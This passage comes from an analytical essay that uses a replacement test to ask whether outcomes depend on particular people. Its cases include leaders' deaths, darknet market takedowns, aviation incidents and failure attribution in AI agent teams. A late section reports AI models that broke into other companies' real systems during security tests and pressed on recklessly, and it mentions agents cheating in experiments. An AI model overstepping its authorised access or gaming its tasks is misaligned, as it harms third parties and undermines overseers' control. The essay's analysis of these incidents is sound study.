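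Growth fell by only 0.1 percentage points on average after a leader's death. Leaders could still matter, because the average change would be zero if half of all successors raised growth by three points and the other half lowered it by three. Jones and Olken therefore measured how widely the changes varied, and found that their variance was 31 percent higher around leaders' deaths than normal.

They used this figure to estimate θ, the effect on growth of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality,

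θ = σ √((J − 1) / T),

where σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth (6 percentage points), T is the number of years in each period (5), and J is the ratio of the observed variance to the normal one (1.312). The result is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, which would make a country 16 percent richer after a decade. If successors tend to resemble their predecessors, the true effect is larger, because each death then reveals less of it. The evidence is good but not overwhelming. One of the two main statistical tests gave a probability of just under 2 percent that chance alone would produce such a result, and the other gave just under 6 percent.

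Almost all of the effect came from autocracies. Among the 29 autocrats, a one-standard-deviation increase in leader quality raised annual growth by 2.1 percentage points. Among the 22 democratic leaders, growth varied no more than usual. Jones and Olken's explanation is that parties, legislatures and voters restrain democratic leaders. Similarly, they found strong effects in autocracies without political parties and detected no effect in autocracies with them. These groups contained only nine and fifteen leaders, respectively. The results fit Sterelny's suggestion that command-and-control institutions make history more contingent.

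The result for democracies may also be due to similarity between successive leaders. A party that loses its prime minister usually chooses another from its own ranks, and if the two have similar views, growth may not change even though a very different leader would have changed it. Jones and Olken acknowledge that their tests can miss an effect when successive leaders are alike. Growth in democracies may therefore be robust to replacing a leader with the usual kind of successor, but we can't tell from these deaths whether an outsider would have changed it.

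Jones and Olken found that inflation changed after the deaths of autocrats, but they found no unusual changes in wars at home or abroad. Wars are rare, so 57 deaths may be too few to reveal an effect.

Individual cases are more dramatic but less informative. Mozambique's economy shrank by an average of 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and grew by 2.4 percent a year afterwards. His successor moved towards free markets and peace with the country's insurgents, but other things were changing too. *Leader Value Added* points out that we can infer little about a particular leader's contribution from evidence that leaders matter in general.

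### Star scientists

Losing a leading scientist can have lasting effects, even though scientists work under less central direction than an autocracy. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Wang and Graff Zivin (2010) studied 112 academic stars who died early and unexpectedly. Their collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and stayed lower. The decline depended more on whether a collaborator had worked on similar ideas than on physical or social closeness to the star. Azoulay and colleagues infer from this that the stars' ideas had been helping their collaborators.

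Later research by Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, described in Organizations and Markets' *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015), looked at the fields of star scientists who had died. The stars' collaborators published much less in those fields after the deaths, but other scientists published 8 percent more. The additional papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited, and many came from people who had not worked in the field before.

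The field was therefore robust to losing its star if the outcome is that scientists keep publishing important work on the subject, but much less robust if the outcome is that this group keeps developing its ideas. The newcomers could presumably have entered the field earlier, but did so only after the star had died. A list of the people competing for a position while somebody still holds it may thus leave out some of the most likely replacements.

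### Chief executives

*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) used hospital stays to study chief executives, drawing on data from 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. A hospital stay removes an executive temporarily, much as a distraction removes one of Critch's walkers. The firm and its executive are the same before and after the stay, so the results don't just reflect good firms hiring good executives.

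Bennedsen and colleagues found that chief executives' hospital stays had a significant effect on profitability and investment. The effect was larger for younger executives, in growing or family-controlled firms, and in industries that depend heavily on skilled people. Hospital stays by other senior executives did not have similar effects. In an earlier draft from 2010, they found that firms declined after the death of a chief executive but not after the death of a board member. Firms also declined after a death in the chief executive's family, when the executive was still in the job but presumably distracted.

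A hospital stay can't show whether chief executives are hard to replace, because the board doesn't appoint a new one when the absence lasts only a fortnight. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, looked at how share prices responded to executives' deaths, after which companies do need a successor. They concluded that many chief executives reduce shareholder value, and that the deaths of old ones tend to increase it. The share price reactions also predicted changes in operating performance, so shareholders seem to have known which executives were doing badly.

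A company can therefore suffer when its chief executive is away and benefit when someone else takes the job. But the two studies cover different companies, so they don't prove that both happen at the same one.

### Ordinary workers

In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) used German social security records to study about 34,000 unexpected deaths at firms with three to 30 full-time employees. They excluded anyone who had been in hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years. For each death, they found a similar firm with a worker of the same age and sex and similar pay who had not died.

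The comparison matters because workers also leave for ordinary reasons. By the first annual count after the deaths, 13 percent of the comparison workers no longer worked at their firms, and after five years the figure was 43 percent. Many of the workers who died would therefore have left within a few years anyway.

At the first count, about six months after the average death, the affected firms had 0.34 fewer workers than the comparison firms and had already made up about 60 percent of the loss. The gap was 0.12 workers a year later, and after that Jäger and colleagues could no longer detect one. The firms had hired an additional 0.40 workers by the first count, 0.23 in the following year and 0.08 in the year after that. The new employees were older and more experienced than those the firms would otherwise have hired, so the firms seem to have looked for somebody like the worker they had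 lost.

These firms were robust to losing a worker if the outcome is the number of employees. But replacing a worker was expensive. The remaining full-time workers earned 0.66 percent more in the year after a death, and were slightly more likely to stay. Over five years, a dead worker's colleagues together earned about €4,200 more, or 13 percent of the dead worker's annual pay. The gains were concentrated among colleagues in the same occupation, whom the firm now needed more. When a manager died, colleagues in other occupations earned less, though this estimate is imprecise.

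From these changes, Jäger and colleagues estimated that replacing a worker costs between 65 and 278 percent of a year's salary, whereas surveys of recruitment and training costs usually give about one month's pay. The estimate depends on a model of how firms set wages, and the lower figure allows for the possibility that some of the extra pay was for longer hours. The records contain no suitable data on revenue or productivity, so it is unclear how much of the lost skill the newcomers replaced, and a firm with the same number of employees may be producing less.

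### Closing a drug market

Police remove people and businesses hoping to shrink a harmful trade. Darknet markets, websites where anonymous buyers and sellers trade mostly in illegal drugs, are unusually good places to see whether this works. Many require customers to leave feedback after each purchase, so researchers can estimate sales by counting it.

Silk Road, the first successful darknet market, opened in February 2011. Independent sellers traded on the site, which held each buyer's payment until the goods arrived and published ratings of the sellers. In October 2013 the FBI closed it and arrested its operator. Soska and Christin (2015), in *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, estimated that its customers spent about $300,000 a day earlier in 2013. Many traders moved to two rivals, Black Market Reloaded and Sheep Marketplace, but both soon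 closed, and Sheep's operators apparently stole their customers' money. But by late January 2014, total sales on darknet markets were far above their level before Silk Road closed.

In November 2014, American and European police closed its successor, Silk Road 2.0, and several smaller markets in Operation Onymous. Soska and Christin found that total sales recovered to more than half their previous level within weeks. In *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017) followed five large markets, three of which the police had closed. Sales fell for about nine weeks, then rose well above their old level on the two markets that stayed open, Agora and Evolution. Prices did not rise, so buyers did not seem to be competing for scarce drugs.

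Police choose their targets and tend to go after large markets, so these removals were not exogenous. Neither study had a comparison group of markets that the police operation could not have affected. The trade had also been growing, so a return to its old level was not necessarily a full recovery. If sales would otherwise have grown by 5 percent a month, a trade that regained its old level after two months would still be 9 percent smaller than it would have been without the closures. After both operations, sales rose far above the old level, which is more convincing evidence of recovery.

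The mix of goods sold took longer to recover than total sales. Cannabis normally made up about a quarter of sales, but its share rose to as much as half after police closures and large thefts. Soska and Christin suggest that traders preferred a drug with lighter penalties while the markets felt unsafe. The usual mix returned after two to three months.

### Whether the sellers were replaced

A recovery in sales shows that no single market was indispensable, but the same sellers may have moved to other markets. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni checked how many dealers were still selling on Agora or Evolution after Operation Onymous.

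| Where the dealers had been selling | Still selling after 4 weeks | Still selling after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Only on markets that police closed | 6% | 8% |
| Only on markets that survived | 75% | 81% |
| On both | 86% | 89% |

The figures in the first row suggest that most of the displaced dealers quit dealing and others took their customers. But some who seemed to quit may have changed their names or moved to other markets, and the data had many gaps.

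Ladegaard, in *Crime displacement in digital drug markets*, disputes that so few moved. Of 672 sellers active on Silk Road 2.0 shortly before it closed, 357 sold on Agora afterwards and 298 on Evolution, with some probably using both. Ladegaard suggests that the studies disagree because they covered different markets and used data of different quality. Much of the gap may have a simpler explanation, which is that the 6 to 8 percent figure leaves out everyone who was already selling on a surviving market, while Ladegaard counted all the sellers on Silk Road 2.0. Sellers who were already on another market mostly kept selling. If both studies are roughly right, the trade recovered through a mixture of old sellers with other outlets and new sellers, and it was more clearly robust to replacing websites than to replacing the people who used them.

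An arrest gives more direct evidence about sellers. In December 2014, Dutch police arrested the man behind HollandOnline, one of the two largest Dutch sellers of MDMA (ecstasy) on Agora. They did not announce the arrest for three months, so rivals had little reason to fear it. Ladegaard compared the weekly sales of HollandOnline and 18 other established Dutch sellers before the arrest and after the Christmas holidays. HollandOnline had been earning about $11,800 a week. The other sellers' combined weekly sales rose from $33,200 to $40,200, which replaced 59 percent of HollandOnline's sales. Sales rose for ten of the 18 and fell for eight.

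Total sales by these 19 sellers fell by 11 percent. Ladegaard describes the decline in Dutch MDMA sales as significant, but in the statistical model that adjusts for Christmas and website failures, the decline is only about 2 percent, with a standard error of 10. It is therefore unclear whether the arrest reduced the trade at all, though it increased sales for HollandOnline's most successful rivals.

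Some police operations have had longer effects. After Operation Onymous, the number of available darknet markets fell from 19 to 12, then reached 22 about six months later. In July 2017, American and Dutch police closed two large markets, AlphaBay and Hansa, and the number fell from 26 to 17, where it still stood almost eleven months later. Before closing Hansa, Dutch police had secretly run it for nearly a month and collected information about sellers who fled there from AlphaBay. This may have made traders less willing to trust replacement markets, which would have weakened the control loop that had restored the trade before. The number of markets is a poor measure of sales, though, since one large market can replace several small ones.

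### Crackdowns on Mexican traffickers

Darknet studies provide little evidence about violence, partly because buyers and sellers never have to meet. In Mexico, violence has been one of the main harms of the drug trade. The government began a major campaign against trafficking organisations in 2006 and sought to capture or kill their leaders.

*The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (2015), by Gabriela Calderón, Gustavo Robles and colleagues, compared municipalities where the authorities had removed a leader with similar places where they had not. Killings connected to the drug trade increased after a leader's removal, mostly within six months. Homicides among the general population also increased, and this effect lasted longer. Removing lieutenants seemed to increase violence only in places on the transport network. The authorities may have found it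 easier to catch leaders whose organisations were already falling apart, so the timing of these removals is less clearly exogenous than that of a heart attack.

Melissa Dell's *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (2015) deals with this problem by studying close mayoral elections. Mayors from the National Action Party, which led the federal campaign, were more likely to support crackdowns. Chance largely decides who wins a near tie, so towns where the party barely won should resemble those where it barely lost. Drug-related violence rose substantially after the party's narrow victories. The evidence suggested that crackdowns had weakened the local traffickers and that rivals were trying to take their territory. Dell also used a model of the road network to show that these victories diverted drugs to other routes.

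Here the replaced participant was the mayor, and the effect on the drug trade differed between the town and the country as a whole. Drugs could stop passing through the town and still reach the United States by another road, though neither study shows that total exports were unchanged.

Violence is a harder case for the test. It increased after the removals, so they clearly mattered. The struggle to fill an empty place can do more harm than the person who used to occupy it. Yet the process still passes under the definition given earlier, because the removals did not reduce the probability or amount of harm. Reports of such results should therefore give the direction of the change as well as its size.

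### From an empty place to a new occupant

People who are removed tend to be replaced over time, so two researchers could study the same removal and reach opposite conclusions if one stopped counting sooner. In the German firms, the first count after a death mostly measured how well a firm coped while the gap was only partly filled, and the third measured how well the firm had filled it. In drug markets, the first few weeks show what happens when customers have fewer places to buy, and later months show what happens once other sellers have expanded.

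How quickly this happens depends on the supply of substitutes. A new darknet market can copy the design of an old one, and a dealer can open an account there without needing new premises. A small firm may have to search for months for someone with the right training. Jäger and colleagues found larger pay rises after deaths in places with relatively few workers in the same occupation, as expected if substitutes were scarce, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rapid recovery of online drug sales is therefore weak evidence about industries where a newcomer needs rare skills or a factory.

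Unlike a death from natural causes, a dismissal or arrest can also deter other people. After Operation Onymous, sales fell for a time even on Agora and Evolution, which the police had not acted against, probably because traders there feared they would be next. A study of such deaths would miss this deterrence and could make a process look more robust to punishment than it is.

The cleanest designs also measure the effect of one departure at a time, so they largely exclude cases where several people are replaced at once. Jäger and colleagues dropped firms where several workers had died in the same year, in case a disaster had affected the firm in other ways. Jones and Olken dropped five leaders who had died soon after another leader in the same country, because they could not separate the effects of the two deaths. These exclusions were sensible, but a firm that can replace one of its 14 workers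 within two years might not survive losing seven at once, and a democracy that changes little when its prime minister dies might change a great deal if it lost the whole cabinet too.

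## Telling a process from a one-off accident

Drug sales and economic growth go on all the time, so researchers can compare them before and after somebody leaves. They can't do this for a disaster that has happened only once. Almost any disaster can look like a one-off accident, because investigators can usually find an error or fault without which it would not have happened. Disasters that an agent-agnostic process produces also have such triggers, so finding one does not rule out a process.

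### Flash wars

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* includes two stories that Critch calls flash wars. In both, two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each hopes to deter the other from attacking. In the first story, both countries set their systems to retaliate automatically with everything they have. Country A's system malfunctions and triggers a war that kills everyone. In the second, teams of people watch the systems' output, with public orders to annihilate the enemy if an attack seems to be under way. Country A's system also malfunctions in this story and gives one of the teams false information, which leads to the same war.

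Critch accepts that one could call these wars accidents, and that more reliable detection would make them less likely. But a false alarm does harm only if someone has promised to respond with annihilation. Critch therefore also counts the practice of deterring threats with threats as an essential cause, and concludes that "harmful accident" and "harmful agent-agnostic process" can both describe the same event.

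Replacing the machines with people makes no difference in these stories because the people obey. A real officer might doubt the alarm, so the second story is robust only if the replacement pool consists of officers who follow orders.

In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. Critch also suggests that building such a system may itself be an agent-agnostic process, because engineers often fix the problems of one tight coupling by adding another. Each breakdown would then have its own trigger, but the process would keep creating the conditions for the next one.

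Both labels can apply, so it helps to separate the event from its rate when deciding whether to repair the sensor or negotiate with the enemy. Suppose each country's system has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each year, and both retaliate automatically. The yearly risk of war is about 2 percent. If engineers had replaced Country A's system with an equally reliable one the day before the malfunction, this war would almost certainly not have happened, but the risk in later years would still have been about 2 percent. This war was therefore an accident, but the rate of such wars was robust to replacing the part that failed.

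### The event and its rate

The same distinction applies to people and companies. Suppose ten actors each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in any year. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.99^10, or 90.44 percent, so the yearly risk is 9.56 percent. In a second group, one actor has a 9 percent chance and the other nine have 0.05 percent each, which gives almost the same total risk. The table shows how the risk changes when a careful newcomer with a 0.05 percent chance replaces one actor in the first group or the dangerous actor in the second.

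| Group | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after | Risk over ten years, before | Risk over ten years, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten actors at 1% each | 9.56% | 8.69% | 63% | 60% |
| One actor at 9%, nine at 0.05% | 9.41% | 0.50% | 63% | 5% |

After a disaster in either group, an investigator could truthfully report that it would not have happened that day without one actor's error. Dismissing that actor will usually solve the problem in the second group but will do very little in the first, where nine others are just as dangerous.

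The first group is robust to one replacement even without a control loop, because it has many possible triggers, like the avalanche with many hikers. But replacing all ten actors with careful ones would lower the yearly risk to 0.50 percent. A control loop would make the group even more robust. If competition pushed the careful newcomer to cut the same corners as everyone else, the risk would soon return to 9.56 percent.

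We cannot tell from one disaster which group we are in, but a second one can help. If no one has been replaced, the chance that a different actor causes the second disaster is 90 percent in the first group and about 9 percent in the second. A second disaster caused by a different actor is therefore good evidence that the danger does not come from one bad participant.

Commercial aviation, unusually, has enough flights to compare accident rates. The psychologist James Reason (1997) notes in *Engineering a Safety Culture* that airlines everywhere fly much the same aircraft with similarly trained crews. Yet in 1995 a passenger's chance of being in an accident with at least one death ranged from 1 in 260,000 on the worst airlines to 1 in 11 million on the best, a factor of 42. Reason attributes most of the difference to safety culture, meaning an organisation's shared beliefs and habits about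 safety. If he is right, each crash may have its own pilot error or broken part, but the accident rate depends mostly on the airline. The factor of 42 probably exaggerates the difference, because fatal accidents are so rare that a single crash can put a small airline among the worst.

A rate can be estimated sooner from near misses than from crashes, but the number of reports also depends on how willing people are to report. At British Airways, the filing rate for safety reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, but the number classed as severe or high risk fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. Someone counting all the reports together would have thought that flying was becoming more dangerous.

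### The substitution test

Accident investigators already use a form of replacement test. Neil Johnston, who worked on human factors in aviation, proposed it in 1995, and Reason's book made it part of a widely copied procedure. The investigator imagines replacing the person who made the error with someone from the same line of work who has comparable qualifications and experience, and considers whether the replacement would probably have behaved differently, given how events unfolded and how they looked to those involved at the time. If not, Johnston thought blaming the person would only hide faults in the system. Reason suggested also asking the person's actual colleagues whether they could be sure they would not have done something similar.

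In Reason's decision tree, the test comes after questions about intended harm, drugs or alcohol, and knowing violations of safety procedures. Someone who passes has made a blameless error, though a history of unsafe acts may call for extra training. Someone who fails may still not be at fault, because the organisation may have trained them badly or given them a job they were too inexperienced for. The tree suggests possible negligence only if the organisation did neither.

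The English health service has moved the test to the front. NHS England's *Being fair tool* is for the rare cases in which an investigation of the wider system raises concerns about one person's conduct. First, the investigators consider whether colleagues in the same kind of job, with a similar background, would have done the same thing. If so, they go back to investigating the system, unless they still suspect recklessness, wilful neglect or malice. If not, or if they are unsure, they check three more things:

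- whether the person received the training that their peers did
- whether the investigators have considered the person's background, including differences in training between countries
- whether supervision was as it should have been.

If the investigators find a gap in any of these, they also return to examining the system. Otherwise, they ask whether there were workable protocols, whether anyone meant harm, whether illness or drugs played a part, and whether there were mitigating circumstances.

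NHS England's "Being Fair" tool replaced a 2018 guide, according to AHCS's *NHS England launch “Being Fair” tool for fair responses to safety incidents*. EPUT, an NHS trust in Essex, has published a copy of an older flowchart in which the substitution test comes fourth. The NMC, which regulates British nurses and midwives, similarly advises employers in *Promote a just culture* that if a similar person would have made the same decision, there are likely to be wider issues to address.

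The substitution test is narrower than the replacement test because it covers only what the substitute would have done, not whether the accident would still have happened. Its threshold is also low: if 60 percent of peers would have made the same error, the person passes, even though a randomly chosen peer would have had a 40 percent chance of avoiding it. That may be a fair threshold for deciding whom to punish, but someone trying to prevent the next accident needs to know what percentage of peers would have made the error.

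More importantly, the test can be wrong in both directions about how often an error will recur. Suppose every pilot would misread the instruments during a combination of failures that occurs once in a century. A pilot who did so passes the test, but the accident may well be a one-off. Conversely, suppose nurses misread a confusing label one time in a hundred. A nurse who misreads it fails the test, because almost any peer would have read it correctly on that occasion. But if the hospital's nurses read the label 10,000 times a year, they will make about a hundred such errors, whoever the hospital employs. The test therefore needs to be combined with an estimate of how often the same circumstances arise and how often they lead to an error.

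### Hindsight and disagreement

Investigators apply the substitution test after something has gone wrong, when the right action seems obvious. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable than it was, and outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because it turned out badly. *Complexity in simulation-based education* describes hindsight bias as robust across ages, cultures and many fields, including accident investigation, and cites a review that found over 800 articles about it.

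In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) showed 212 people three invented hospital incidents and the findings of an investigation. The events in each incident stayed the same, but the patient suffered little or no harm, severe harm or death. On a scale from 1 to 5, average ratings of the staff's responsibility rose from 2.99 to 3.16 to 3.25 as the outcome worsened. Of the 100 members of the public, 25 chose at least one punitive recommendation when there was little or no harm and 34 when the patient died. Among 41 experts on patient safety or incident investigation, the numbers were 6 and 10.

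These effects are modest, and ratings of how avoidable the incidents were did not change with the outcome. The substitution question is arguably closer to avoidability than to responsibility, so the severity of the harm may affect it less. But all the participants knew that something had gone wrong, and they rated all the incidents as highly avoidable, at about 4 out of 5, as one would expect if hindsight had already raised the ratings.

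Supervisors of trainee family doctors in Rotterdam showed a larger effect. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors marked trainees' diagnostic decisions in six ambiguous cases. Only the last sentence of each case, which gave the outcome, varied. The average mark was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly, which is close to a fail (5 or below).

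If hindsight affects the substitution test in the same way, investigators will too often conclude that a competent peer would have acted differently. They will then treat the harm as one person's lapse, and will miss harmful processes more often than they find ones that don't exist. To counter this, investigators could describe the situation to real peers up to the moment of decision, without saying how it ended, and ask them what they would do.

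People also disagree about how to classify errors. In *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026) had 449 health workers, managers and representatives of the public watch short animated incidents and classify the behaviour as honest error, at-risk or reckless. Only 48.4 percent of the classifications matched those the researchers had chosen in advance, compared with the third expected from random guessing. The figure for reckless behaviour was 67.4 percent, so the difficulty lies mostly in the milder cases. Because the researchers' choices were not an independent standard, a mismatch does not prove that the participant was wrong.

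Reviewers can agree much better when they have a structured form and a more factual question. In *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization*, reviewers of 430 deaths after surgery looked for errors in areas such as communication, leadership and decision-making, and reached overall agreement in 84.9 percent of cases. None of these experiments measured agreement on the substitution question, which may be harder than either task because it requires a judgement about people who were not there.

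### The Uber crash

The fatal Uber crash of 2018 shows how the substitution test can help investigators look beyond the first suspected cause. Zwetsloot and Dafoe trace the death to engineers who had switched off the emergency brake under pressure to make the car look good, though commentators initially blamed the car's vision system.

Johnston's test keeps that pressure in place, so another experienced engineer would probably have switched off the brake too, especially since this was one of several dangerous compromises on safety. However, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's evidence covers only what the engineers reportedly feared, not what other engineers would have done. They also acknowledge that more engineers, or more capable ones, might have helped.

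If substitute engineers would have acted the same way, one can repeat the test on the people who put them under pressure. Many chief executives would have considered closing the unit, since it reportedly had poor market prospects, though some might not have. One can then test the company by imagining another developer of self-driving cars in Uber's position. A level at which a substitute would have behaved differently is a promising place to intervene. If there is no such level, the rules for the whole industry may need to change. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend roughly this when they call for regulation and legal liability that all companies know about in advance.

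Their account covers only one company, though, so it cannot show whether Uber was like one of the ten actors at 1 percent or the single actor at 9 percent. To tell, we would need to know how often other developers disabled safety features during road tests and how many miles they drove with those features off. Replacing Uber's management might have been enough if no other developer did this, but if many did, the crash was the first visible result of a common practice, and disciplining Uber's engineers would have done little to protect other pedestrians.

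### Looking for the decisive error in AI teams

Unlike crash investigators, developers of AI agents can run the same situation again. Yet most researchers who study why teams of agents fail start from the opposite question to the replacement test. They look for the one error whose correction would have turned failure into success.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call an agent's action at a given step the decisive error if the team failed but would have succeeded with a correct action in its place. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts. They collected 184 failures from 127 systems of AI agents in a dataset called Who&When, and three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. The experts were uncertain about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels before they discussed them.

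This definition assumes an extremely favourable replacement, in which everything before the error stays the same and the later actions are corrected along with it. Suppose one agent misreads a table and another would have botched the calculation even with the right figures. The definition counts the misreading as decisive because correcting it also corrects the calculation, but in practice the team would still have failed. The method will therefore attribute a failure to one agent even when replacing that agent would not have prevented it.

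Language models were poor at finding the labelled errors in 2025 but have improved considerably. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which earlier steps each step took information from, then trace how suspicious steps affected the result.

| Method | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best methods of Zhang and colleagues (2025) | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
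| Deng and colleagues (2026) | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues (2026) | 300 text cases from Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Better models alone do not explain the improvement. When Deng and colleagues gave the same model whole Who&When logs and simply asked it to find the error, it found the right step only 17.9 percent of the time.

The last row needs more care because of how Who&When Pro was built. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers inserted an error into successful runs and kept the 12,326 cases in which the run then failed. This gives the labels a much firmer causal basis than an expert's opinion. But it also means every failure in the collection is, by construction, a one-off accident, so a method can score 80 percent there without being able to recognise a failure that has no single cause.

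Experts often disagree about which step caused an ordinary failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three specialists independently mark the steps that caused failures in 289 logs, and the specialists differed in up to about 60 percent of cases. One specialist might think that the agents should have searched the web first, while another would accept starting with code. They disagreed about what a good substitute would have done, and the same question makes the substitution test difficult in hospitals.

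### Failures with no decisive step

Restarting an agent partway through a failed run shows where it lost its chance of success. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with an AI agent that repairs software. They rebuilt the situation after various steps, let the agent continue many times from each, and counted how often it succeeded. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' definition, this method lets the agent keep making its usual mistakes.

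Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if one drop in the chance of success accounts for at least half of the total loss, and erosion otherwise. Suppose the chance starts at 60 percent. If it falls to 55 percent, then to 5, then to zero, the failure is a cliff, because the second drop accounts for 50 of the 60 points lost. If it falls by ten points at each of six steps, the failure is erosion. Of 47 failures, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosion. With a weaker agent, 40 of 60 failures were erosion.

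Correcting one step in an eroding run would usually have left the agent likely to fail at a later step. Of the failures in these experiments, erosion therefore comes closest to being robust to changing a single action. Each run involved only one agent, so this is weak evidence about groups, but it shows that an agent can fail without making a single decisive error, even in a short task with a clear result.

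Shen and colleagues asked four language models to read the record of each failed run and mark the first mistake. Only 7 of their 162 marks fell on the most damaging step, and at 66 percent of the marked steps the agent's chance of success had not fallen at all. The two newest models also found mistakes in eight of ten runs that had succeeded. The damage often came early, when the agent adopted a wrong idea while doing something that looked harmless. In one run, a search that led the agent to the wrong part of the program cut its chance of success from 28 percent to zero.

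The distinction between event and rate applies here too. Shen and colleagues gave the stronger agent 150 tasks, eight times each. It failed 28 of them every time. It had hardly any chance on those from the start, so there was no point in looking for the step where it failed. The weaker agent failed 65 tasks every time. Many of those failures were robust to rerunning the same agent, but not to replacing it with a better one.

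Reruns can also mislead. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that blaming a failure on something in an agent's history requires restoring the situation, changing only that thing and letting the agent continue. They also tested whether restoring a saved situation reproduces the original run, using a simple program in place of an AI agent and 24 situations in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in nine situations when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved files had left out the position in the random number sequence that determined which tools failed, and adding it removed the differences.

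Damage can also outlast the agent that caused it, as the accepted cheats did in Vaid's experiments. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which coding agents fixed 58.9 percent of bugs when they started from correctly repaired software, but 36.5 percent when they inherited the results of earlier work. An investigator who examined only the agent at work when the failure appeared would have blamed many agents for their predecessors' mistakes.

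### AI models that entered real systems during tests

In 2026 several AI companies found that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July 30 and September 9. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta confirmed a similar case, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google also confirmed one, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

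Taken individually, Anthropic's incidents were accidents. Each depended on a particular fault, because a model without an internet connection could not have reached anyone. But such incidents happened at three companies, which makes it much less likely that one careless developer was the problem. In the ten-actor example, three different actors would cause the three disasters 72 percent of the time if all ten were equally dangerous, but only about 0.6 percent of the time if one actor posed nearly all the risk.

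That calculation assumes the actors err independently, which may be false here. AI companies test for similar dangers and may set up their tests in similar ways or rely on the same tools and outside suppliers. A weakness in a shared practice could then cause incidents at all three. The incidents would be robust to replacing one company with another, but they would stop once everyone corrected the practice. That would make them closer to a product recall than to the Production Web, unless something such as pressure to test quickly kept bringing the weakness back.

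The models' behaviour also mattered. Anthropic judged it misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, which exclude a separate incident that British government testers reported. Anthropic was assessing its own models, but it had no obvious reason to invent a finding of recklessness. The finding suggests that a more cautious model might have noticed and stopped in the same badly configured test.

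Developers could check this by giving different models the same clues in a sealed copy of the test and counting how many carry on. If nearly all do, replacing the model would have made little difference. If some reliably stop, the incidents depended on the choice of model as well as on the faulty set-up. Vaid's experiments give some reason to expect differences, since models in the same position ranged from almost always cheating to never cheating.

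Judging how common the incidents are also requires knowing how many tests were run. Four incidents in a hundred tests would be alarming, while four in a million would suggest that the usual safeguards nearly always work. One company's disclosure may also prompt others to search their records, so that incidents from many months come to light together. The most informative evidence will come after the companies repair their tests. If the incidents then stop everywhere, the shared practice was probably the main cause. If models keep reaching real systems through new and unrelated faults, correcting each fault will not be enough, and the companies will need to change how the models respond to signs that a test involves real systems, or how much testing they attempt with so little checking.

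## Telling a process from a coordinated collective

If 15 percent of a company's employees leave each year, and everyone is equally likely to go, only about 20 percent of the original staff remain after ten years. The company may still make the same products for the same customers. Armies and churches outlive all their members. These organisations can pass the replacement test even though their members share a plan or a way of making decisions, so passing it does not rule out a coordinated collective. Neither does meeting List and Spiekermann's condition for group-level explanations, which is robustness to changes in individual attitudes and actions.

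Two imaginary towns show the problem. Each has four petrol stations, and drivers in both pay 10 cents a litre more than they would if the stations competed hard. In one town, the stations have four independent owners, who can read one another's roadside signs and have learned that rivals match any price cut within hours. Prices have crept up to a level that none of the owners chose. In the other town, one company owns all four stations, and its head office chose the price to maximise profit. Replacing one of the four owners, or one manager at head office, with a typical substitute would probably leave the price unchanged.

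The difference matters to anyone who wants cheaper petrol. The company can lower all four prices by changing its mind, so it makes sense to negotiate with it or fine it. An independent owner who cut the price would set off a price war, but prices would probably rise again afterwards, and nobody could commit all four owners to keeping them low.

### What makes a group an agent

The philosopher Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a company can have intentions of its own because it has a "corporate internal decision structure". This consists of an organisation chart, which shows who may decide what, and rules for recognising a decision as the company's. A manager who says petrol is too cheap is expressing a personal opinion, but if the pricing committee votes to raise the price under the company's rules, the company has decided, whoever sits on the committee.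 French's account explains why firms survive turnover so well, because the positions and rules stay when the people leave.

Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a more formal argument in *Group Agency* (2011). They think of a group agent as a group that acts on aims and beliefs, and they argue that these cannot always be a simple summary of what the members think. Suppose the petrol company's three directors agree that they should raise the price only if drivers would keep buying locally and the regulator would not object.

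| | Drivers would stay | Regulator would not object | Raise the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

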